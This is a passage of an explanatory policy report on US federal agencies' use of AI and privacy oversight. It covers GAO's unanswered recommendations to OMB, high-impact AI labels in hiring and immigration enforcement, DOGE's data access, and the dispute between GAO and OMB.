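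The public inventory also leaves out many AI uses. GAO found that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) had 126 active uses in June 2025, but 65 were either too sensitive to publish or exempt research. The Defense Department, which had 378 uses by February 2026 according to GAO, doesn't have to take part. Agencies can also report common office tasks, such as summarizing long reports or searching agency information, as a group. An OMB official said in April that more than three-quarters of the largest agencies had given at least one major chatbot to 10,000 or more employees in 2025. The inventory wouldn't show whether a caseworker had pasted a borrower's letter into one of these chatbots.

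### What agencies' own policies add

NASA told FedScoop that all its AI uses had undergone an impact assessment, although OMB requires one only for high-impact AI. Most of NASA's AI is for research, so the practice probably protects few personal records. Still, it suggests that an agency can assess hundreds of uses, though NASA didn't say how thorough the assessments were.

The IRS has a detailed AI policy, but its documentation has not kept up. When staff conclude that a use OMB presumes to be high-impact is not, the policy calls for an official to review the decision and override it if necessary. It also provides for independent reviews of high-impact uses, waivers and these decisions. *Data documentation for IRS's AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* (Bracken, 2026) describes an audit by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration, which found that four of five AI uses had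 no documents on testing. Managers said they had checked the data but had not prioritized documenting or standardizing the procedures.

The IRS agreed to complete impact assessments for its deployed high-impact AI by November 2026, seven months after OMB's deadline. OMB had already clearly required these assessments, so more privacy guidance might have improved them but probably would not have led the IRS to complete them sooner.

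The Small Business Administration (SBA) had not finished an AI strategy or generative AI policy as of September 2026, according to an inspector general's advisory covered by Bracken (2026) in *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game*. OMB had set deadlines for both in 2025. The inspector general also told the SBA to create a process for updating its privacy, data and cybersecurity policies. The agency agreed with all the recommendations and said it had focused on improving its networks and cloud computing first. A list of privacy risks from OMB would have given the SBA material for its policy, but the agency was late with nearly everything, even where OMB had been specific.

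Three smaller agencies, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the Export-Import Bank and the Federal Housing Finance Agency, reported no high-impact AI in their compliance plans but described how they would assess it, according to FedScoop. The Labor Department has developed its own impact assessment form.

### How the high-impact label decides protection

M-25-21 presumes that AI used for pre-employment screening is high-impact, but the hiring memo that the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) issued on August 27, 2026, treats four uses of AI as generally not high-impact. *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (Alder, 2026) lists them as writing job announcements, evaluating applicants, reviewing files before an offer and analyzing hiring statistics. Agencies that accept this advice don't have to apply OMB's minimum practices to such tools, but the Privacy Act and the rules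 on PIAs still apply.

OPM's argument depends on the words "principal basis." OPM says that if an official independently reviews the supporting data, evaluates the reasoning and then adopts the AI's work, the review is the justification for the decision. OPM distinguishes this from just having a human present, which M-25-21 says is not enough to avoid the high-impact label. OPM's chief information officer, Adam Starr, wrote that agencies had been "overly cautious" in treating all hiring AI as high-impact.

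The argument works best when few people apply. Suppose an AI tool scores 1,000 résumés for a job. An official who independently reviewed every file for ten minutes would need 167 hours, or about four working weeks. If the official reads only the 50 with the highest scores, nobody has reviewed the other 950, and the score looks very much like a principal basis for rejecting them. CDT's Quinn Anex-Ries raised a related objection, that a recommendation can strongly influence a hiring decision without formally making it.

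Staff cuts make thorough review less likely. An Agriculture Department technology official called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because of cuts (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). The official was speaking about AI in general, but OPM's reasoning depends on agencies having staff with enough time to check the AI's work.

Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), part of DHS, classified its own hiring tool more cautiously. It began using GPT-4 to score résumés in January 2026 and labeled the tool high-impact, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026). But ICE put the tool into use before it had finished testing it and assessing its impact, and had retired it by July.

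If OMB restored M-24-10's broader test for high-impact AI, most tools that score applicants would probably qualify. GAO's recommendation would not change which tools count as high-impact, because it asked OMB for examples of privacy risks rather than a clearer definition. The examples would still help, because OMB would apply them to agencies' general privacy policies. A personnel office could then consider, for instance, whether a tool might infer an applicant's health from a gap in employment, even if the tool was not labeled high-impact.

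The same dispute has arisen over fraud detection. The SBA ran a pilot to find fraud in pandemic loans, and its managers told the inspector general that the model was not high-impact even though it could flag loans as fraudulent. The inspector general disagreed. The pilot was also missing from the SBA's inventory. OMB's presumption about fraud detection also depends on the words "principal basis," so the managers may have been making the same argument as OPM. Examples in M-25-21 of a fraud model that is high-impact and one that isn't could have settled the question early.

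Agencies across the government decided that 110 AI uses that OMB presumes are high-impact were not. In its January inventory, DHS put 46 of its active uses in this group. They include ELITE, a tool from the data analysis company Palantir that helps deportation officers by using generative AI to extract information from records such as rap sheets and warrants. DHS reasons that the tool only produces standardized addresses and that officers do not base decisions principally on them. But an address can still determine which homes officers visit, and the label does not reflect how much sensitive material the tool reads to find it.

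Agencies have not relabeled risky AI on a massive scale. Brookings matched more than 1,000 AI uses across agencies' 2024 and 2025 inventories. Of those that agencies had considered rights- or safety-impacting under the Biden rules, 175 kept an equivalent label and 32 lost it. Nine of the 32 were law enforcement uses at the Justice Department. Eight other uses gained the label.

An agency that drops the label can also publish less. In July, Customs and Border Protection (CBP), another part of DHS, downgraded a mobile identity tool for travelers and deleted its earlier answers about safeguards, without giving a reason in the inventory. ICE moved a license plate reader back to pilot status, which can exempt it from the minimum practices, although DHS had said the tool became operational in September 2025. CDT's Tom Bowman told FedScoop that "the file gets thinner" when DHS lowers a risk rating.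 OMB could prevent this by requiring agencies to keep earlier answers public and explain each change in the inventory.

The update also showed that ICE had retired "Hurricane Score," a high-impact tool in use since 2019 that predicted whether immigrants awaiting a decision would try to evade the authorities. DHS gave no public explanation, so it is unclear whether OMB's deadline played a part. In *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law*, Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026) still concluded in October that DHS and ICE had failed to meet even minimal transparency standards.

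### Facial recognition and late privacy assessments

The best-documented dispute over a missing PIA concerns Mobile Fortify, an app that immigration agents use to compare a person's face or fingerprints with government records. ICE and CBP began using it in May 2025. By one estimate, ICE had used it more than 100,000 times to identify immigrants and citizens, according to a Wired investigation quoted in beSpacific's *ICE and CBP’s Face-Recognition App Can’t Actually Verify Who People Are*.

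Before writing a PIA, DHS staff fill out a shorter form, a privacy threshold analysis, to decide whether they need one. In a joint letter with other groups, EPIC (2025) objected that ICE had written no PIA for Mobile Fortify, even though the form indicated that the app required one. DHS policy also expects a full PIA for mobile apps that collect biometric data, and notice to people when the app collects their data, according to Biometric Update's *ICE’s use of CBP biometric surveillance app built on paper thin oversight*. The Mobile Fortify form acknowledged that agents would collect faces, fingerprints and locations without notice or consent.

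ICE holds that existing documents can be enough. When it planned a similar app for local police who help with immigration enforcement, its privacy office marked the threshold analysis "sufficient currently" and approved it for three years unless the use of PII changed, according to Biometric Update's *ICE plans to give local police facial recognition app for immigration enforcement*. Lawmakers investigating Mobile Fortify want a separate PIA and a new system of records notice.

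In January 2026, ICE reported that it also had not finished an AI impact assessment for Mobile Fortify and had no appeal process. Techdirt's *Facial Recognition Tech Used To Hunt Migrants* reports that CBP considered its monitoring of the app sufficient, while ICE was still developing its own. OMB had given agencies until April to document these practices, so these gaps did not by themselves breach that deadline. The duty to write a PIA is older and comes from a statute.

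ICE would have had a much weaker case for relying on old PIAs if OMB had issued the advice on AI in PIAs that GAO recommends, and had said that using face recognition on people in the street requires a new assessment. It is less certain that ICE would have complied. DHS already had a stricter policy of its own, and Wired reported that the app was approved only after the department abandoned its privacy rules.

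ICE had a poor record on privacy impact assessments (PIAs) long before the current guidance. It took nearly 20 years to publish one for its Alternatives to Detention program, according to CSIS's *The Cybersecurity Risk at the Heart of Federal Immigration Enforcement*. The program monitors hundreds of thousands of people and includes an app that requires them to check in with selfies, which it verifies by facial recognition. The law required PIAs for almost that whole time, so AI guidance would not have prevented most of the delay. CSIS also says ICE now prioritizes a 2025 executive order on vetting over completing PIAs. If that is right, another OMB memorandum would have limited influence.

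An agency that has considered privacy may still not protect the data well. In October 2026, DHS's inspector general found that the Transportation Security Administration was not properly safeguarding airline passengers' facial recognition data, according to Cope and Ladun (2026). Federal security rules already cover such data, whether or not an agency uses AI on it.

### Do agencies lack guidance or people?

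GAO's 2022 survey remains the broadest evidence that agencies want help. Of the 20 agencies that reported difficulties, 13 blamed a lack of guidance or expertise. Because the survey grouped guidance and expertise together, it doesn't show how many agencies a better memorandum would have helped. Even with better guidance, an agency with no one who understands membership inference would need to hire or train someone.

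Newer evidence points more toward staffing and priorities. Brookings counted only 160 postings since the start of 2025 for full-time federal jobs that explicitly require AI expertise, compared with 318 AI-related postings in 2024 alone. An inspector general's audit, described in Bureaucracy Times' *DOT Systems Missed Required Privacy Reviews* (2026), found that two Transportation Department agencies missed required annual privacy assessments because staff had left and the work was unfunded. The audit was not about AI, but the same offices would have to assess an AI system.

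DHS's experience shows that guidance alone isn't enough. By early 2025, the department had issued AI-specific guidance, appointed a chief AI officer and set up several working groups. Its inspector general still found gaps in its AI governance, according to Biometric Update's *DHS’s compliance with AI privacy, civil liberties requirements lacking, IG says*.

### DOGE's access to personal data

A separate GAO review covers who could access personal data, but not how anyone used AI on it. President Trump created the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) in January 2025 to modernize federal technology and make agencies more efficient. He told agency heads to give it full access to unclassified records and systems. According to Brookings, the AI inventory does not cover any AI that DOGE used.

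GAO's *DOGE* (2026), published on September 29, examined what DOGE teams could access at six agencies and whether they followed security rules. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the Department of Education, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) reported that the teams had access to more than 23 systems, some of which contained PII. None of these four agencies gave GAO enough information to determine the extent of that access. The SBA and VA did not answer GAO's questions about access.

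Only the CFPB, Education and the SEC supplied documents on security, and those were limited. Education said that two of the six people on its DOGE team had access to its systems, but did not say what they could do there. It also disputed a report that one of them could see PII in a particular system. The CFPB showed that six DOGE members had received a privacy briefing and four others had finished security training.

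The CFPB, the Education Department and the SEC withheld information from GAO, citing pending lawsuits or the nature of the information, according to *Agencies largely stonewall GAO on audit of DOGE’s data practices* (Bracken, 2026). NOAA's general counsel argued that GAO had no authority to audit an agency at the request of a committee's ranking member. GAO replied that it has a legal right to the information and routinely obtains and protects similar material in other cybersecurity audits.

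GAO therefore could not show that DOGE misused data at the six agencies, or that the agencies protected it. GAO reached firmer conclusions elsewhere. In April 2026, it reported no evidence that DOGE staff had entered the National Labor Relations Board's systems during the three months it examined. At the Treasury bureau that makes federal payments, GAO found that DOGE had broad access to three payment systems while the bureau had not fully implemented its security and privacy controls. As a result, a DOGE team member failed to secure information properly. By September, the bureau had carried out none of GAO's six recommendations.

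More detailed AI guidance from OMB would have made little difference in these cases. The Treasury bureau was already required to implement controls, and the six agencies withheld information from an auditor, which OMB's AI rules don't address.

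## What has happened to GAO's recommendations?

OMB had taken no publicly known action on either recommendation by early December 2026. A federal statute required OMB to tell Congress by September 22 what it had done or planned to do, but whether it did so is not publicly known. Other agencies have issued contract terms and records rules that concern some of the same gaps. OMB and GAO are also in a broader dispute over GAO's authority, and President Trump has nominated a senior OMB official to run GAO.

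### No reply by summer

GAO still listed both recommendations as open on April 28, 2026, about a month after it published the report. It updates a recommendation's status once it has confirmed what the agency did in response.

On July 28, a reporter asked GAO's Marisol Cruz Cain whether OMB had responded. "We have heard absolutely nothing from OMB," she said, according to MeriTalk. She knew that OMB was working on AI guidance, but not whether it would include the recommendations. She described OMB's guidance as "very lagging" and reactive. The White House had issued a national cybersecurity strategy in March, and she was also waiting for the plan to carry it out, which she hoped would cover privacy more fully than the strategy does.

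Between the GAO report and July 9, OMB added six memoranda to its public list, none with AI or privacy in the title. Two concern data security, one on keeping logs to detect cyberattacks and the other on moving to encryption that can withstand quantum computers. Both could help keep hackers away from personal data, but encryption doesn't limit what personal data appears in a model's output.

The list wouldn't show any information that OMB shared through the two councils it chairs, which could also count toward the second recommendation.

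### The duty to answer

OMB must respond to GAO's recommendations but doesn't have to follow them. Under the statute, as posted by govinfo, the head of an agency that receives a GAO recommendation must submit a written statement on the action "taken or planned." The statement goes to GAO, the main oversight committee in each chamber of Congress and any committee with jurisdiction over the program. It is due before the 181st day after the date of the report, in this case by September 22, 2026. OMB still had eight weeks left to respond when Cruz Cain spoke.

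The statute doesn't require an agency to publish its statement and sets no penalty for failing to send one. OMB could comply by stating that it plans no action. It must also send a statement to the Appropriations Committees with its first budget request after the 180 days, which would normally come in early 2027.

GAO has stronger powers to obtain documents. According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, GAO can send a written demand to the head of an agency, who has 20 days to justify withholding the records. GAO can then report the refusal to the president, OMB and Congress, and finally sue. It could use this process to seek records of OMB's plans, but not to make OMB write guidance.

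GAO closes a recommendation when it confirms that the agency has carried it out or decides that it is no longer valid. The second recommendation will be harder to close than the first because it covers eight subjects, and OMB could address several of them without closing it.

### OMB's record

In January 2026, GAO reported that agencies had implemented 77% of the recommendations it made five years earlier. OMB's rate was 50%, according to GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026), a letter GAO's acting head sent to OMB Director Russell Vought on August 4. This suggests that OMB has a roughly even chance of implementing a given recommendation within five years. The odds could be lower now, because most of those five years fell under the previous administration.

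GAO sends letters like this to draw attention to its priority recommendations, the ones it considers most important. These could, for example, save large amounts of money, improve decisions on major issues or reduce fraud and mismanagement. In June, OMB had 176 open recommendations, 20 of them with priority status. GAO highlighted three areas in the letter: fraud, improper payments and an inventory of federal programs. It didn't mention AI privacy, but it also didn't list all 20 priority recommendations.

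OMB acts on some of GAO's recommendations. In August 2024, 37 of them had priority status. Two years later, OMB had implemented 11, and GAO had closed another eight as no longer valid and removed the priority label from five. But OMB can leave work unfinished for years even when a statute requires it. Congress first called for the program inventory in 2011, and OMB's website still doesn't include every program. GAO cites no statute that requires OMB to carry out its AI privacy recommendations.

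GAO also notes in the letter that Congress can press agencies to act, for example by withholding funds.

### The dispute over GAO's authority

Relations between GAO and OMB have been poor since 2025. In a letter to GAO that May, OMB (2025) complained that it had fewer than 500 employees and about 50 open GAO reviews. Mark Paoletta, then OMB's general counsel, wrote that OMB would keep cooperating, but only in ways that did not "unduly impede" the president's agenda or OMB's other legal duties.

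Two of Paoletta's objections could also apply to the AI privacy report. The first is that GAO reviews programs while agencies are still carrying them out, although the law refers to evaluating results. GAO finished its privacy review before the April deadline for high-impact AI, so this objection has some force against predictions about how agencies will perform, but less against a finding about OMB's guidance, which was already complete.

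The second objection is that GAO's recommendations routinely substitute its own policy views for the president's. This is a weak argument against the first recommendation, in which GAO asks only for examples, but a stronger one against the new rules GAO seeks in the second. OMB has not said whether either objection explains its silence on this report.

Vought went further in September 2025, saying that GAO "shouldn't exist" (Axios' *OMB director says Government Accountability Office "shouldn't exist"*, 2025). In March 2026, the month of the privacy report, he wrote in new guidance on internal controls that OMB had deferred too much to outside bodies such as GAO, "whose views are not binding on the Executive Branch." GAO's recommendations are indeed not binding. But a 1982 law requires agencies to follow internal control standards set by the head of GAO, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Vought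 takes aim at GAO in new guidance* (2026). The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, warned in *OMB’s Latest Attempt to Sideline GAO* that agencies could measure results inconsistently if they set their own controls.

The dispute has affected GAO's daily work. Gene Dodaro, who led GAO until his term ended in December 2025, told senators that month that regular meetings with OMB had stopped. At a staff meeting in May 2026, GAO's leaders named OMB as one of five particularly uncooperative agencies, according to NOTUS's *The Trump Administration Keeps Ghosting Its Congressional Watchdog*. GAO's general counsel, Edda Emmanuelli Perez, told NOTUS that GAO was still getting what it needed for most of its work. Under President Biden, the Department of Education also regularly delayed giving GAO information.

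Some agencies have refused GAO's requests because a committee's ranking member, currently a Democrat, had asked for the review. OMB could not use that argument here because GAO did the privacy review under its own authority. The law allows this, according to the Congressional Research Service's *GAO and Inspector General Recommendations to Agencies*.

Much of the conflict between GAO and OMB is over federal spending rather than AI. GAO has repeatedly found that the administration illegally withheld funds that Congress had approved, and OMB disputes those findings. This conflict makes OMB's silence on AI privacy less surprising, but it doesn't show that OMB disagrees with GAO's recommendations.

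### A nominee from OMB

On November 16, 2026, Trump nominated Eric Ueland, OMB's deputy director for management, to lead GAO. No top OMB official had been nominated to this post before, according to *White House budget aide Ueland slated to head GAO* (Krawzak, 2026). GAO had sent Ueland a copy of its August letter about the recommendations OMB had not fully carried out. If the Senate confirms him, he will run the office that decides whether OMB has carried them out.

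The head of GAO serves a 15-year term and can sue the executive branch for illegally withholding funds, as Rosenberg (2026) notes in *Trump Nominates a Loyalist to Key Watchdog Role*. Democrats called Ueland's nomination an attempt to avoid oversight and said Republicans had rushed the selection and not followed proper procedure. Two Republican senators, Thom Tillis and John Curtis, also expressed doubts. Ueland pledged at his November 19 hearing to oversee the administration he had worked for and said he was not there "as a plant," according to Heckman and Newhouse (2026) in *‘I’m not here as a plant.’ Trump’s GAO pick vows to oversee*.

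A Senate committee had advanced Ueland's nomination by December 1. According to *Trump's GAO pick advanced by committee as Senate tees up year-end confirmation* (Heckman, 2026), Tillis is keeping the nomination out of a vote on a group of nominees, so the Senate would have to consider Ueland separately.

If GAO under Ueland marked the first recommendation as implemented, outsiders could check by looking for the examples in OMB's guidance. The second would be harder to check, because OMB can meet it by sharing information privately among agencies.

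### New terms for AI contracts

The General Services Administration (GSA) has introduced AI terms for its contracts. The terms took effect on October 19, 2026, and include some changes that industry groups requested, according to *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* (Robles, 2026).

GSA changed the scope of its proposed AI clause during drafting. The first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), released in March, would have required contracting officers to insert the clause in any contract for "Artificial Intelligence capabilities." The law firm Wiley, in *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions*, described the proposal as consistent with OMB's purchasing guidance but noted that GSA had not defined "Artificial Intelligence capabilities." In June, GSA proposed a revised clause for contractors that process government data with large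 language models. Another law firm, Venable, wrote in its alert *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026) that the revised clause would impose substantial obligations, including on data protection.

Of the subjects in GAO's second recommendation, the contract terms come closest to addressing best practices and the protection of sensitive data. But they don't apply to AI that agencies build themselves, which is where GAO found best practices missing. The June version also appears to leave out models that don't process language, such as a vendor's fraud model that scores claims from payment dates and bank details. OMB's general rules for buying AI would still apply to that model.

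### Which AI materials agencies must keep

On August 21, 2026, the National Archives sent agencies a memo on which AI materials they must preserve as federal records. Fischer (2026) states in *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* that the memo deals only with records law and sets no privacy policy. But it is relevant to two of GAO's subjects, transparency about data use and model auditing.

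According to the National Archives, copies of agency records used to train AI are likely to be federal records, as are models that an agency writes or pays a contractor to write. If the Department of Education trained a model on loan files, an auditor could therefore later find out which files it had used. But the department could delete the copies only under an approved schedule, so a second set of borrowers' personal data might stay in storage longer. The schedules let agencies destroy some short-lived records as soon as they no longer need them.

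The rules for chatbots are looser. A prompt is likely to be a record if an employee saves it in an agency system and shares it or uses it for official purposes. A prompt kept only for personal convenience is not, and text that remains on a service such as ChatGPT isn't necessarily one either. If a caseworker pastes a borrower's letter into a chatbot and reads the summary on the screen, the agency may have nothing to preserve, although that could change if the caseworker relies on the summary for a decision.

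Ramzanali and Mullins (2026), in *Federal Employees’ AI Prompts Are Records … in Narrow Circumstances*, argue that agencies effectively shield their decisions from oversight if they don't create records of their AI interactions. The borrower in the example could have trouble finding out that anyone had used AI on the letter. An agency that keeps fewer prompts holds fewer copies of private letters, but that doesn't limit what the chatbot company keeps.

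NIST's voluntary guidance also bears on GAO's technical subjects, including protective tools and metrics.

### Reactions to the report

The administration has not publicly responded to the report, but it had already given reasons for keeping AI rules light. When OMB released its memoranda in April 2025, the White House quoted federal technology official Greg Barbaccia as saying they would help the government spend tax money responsibly "while increasing public trust." The White House has also described its broader AI agenda as removing "onerous federal regulations."

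Biometric Update, which reported that phrase, described a growing tension between fast adoption and unfinished privacy guidance. It did not read GAO's report as rejecting the push for AI, and GAO does not suggest that agencies stop using any system. Concern about bureaucracy is a stronger reason to avoid new approval steps than to withhold a list of known risks.

Two years before the report, privacy groups asked OMB for more detailed rules on AI in privacy impact assessments. In 2026, watchdog groups have defended GAO's independence more visibly than they have promoted these recommendations.

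There is little sign that Congress has taken up the report, but that could change in January 2027, when Republicans give up control of Congress. Ranking members who received the report could then become committee chairs, with the power to call hearings and ask OMB for the written statement that was due in September.
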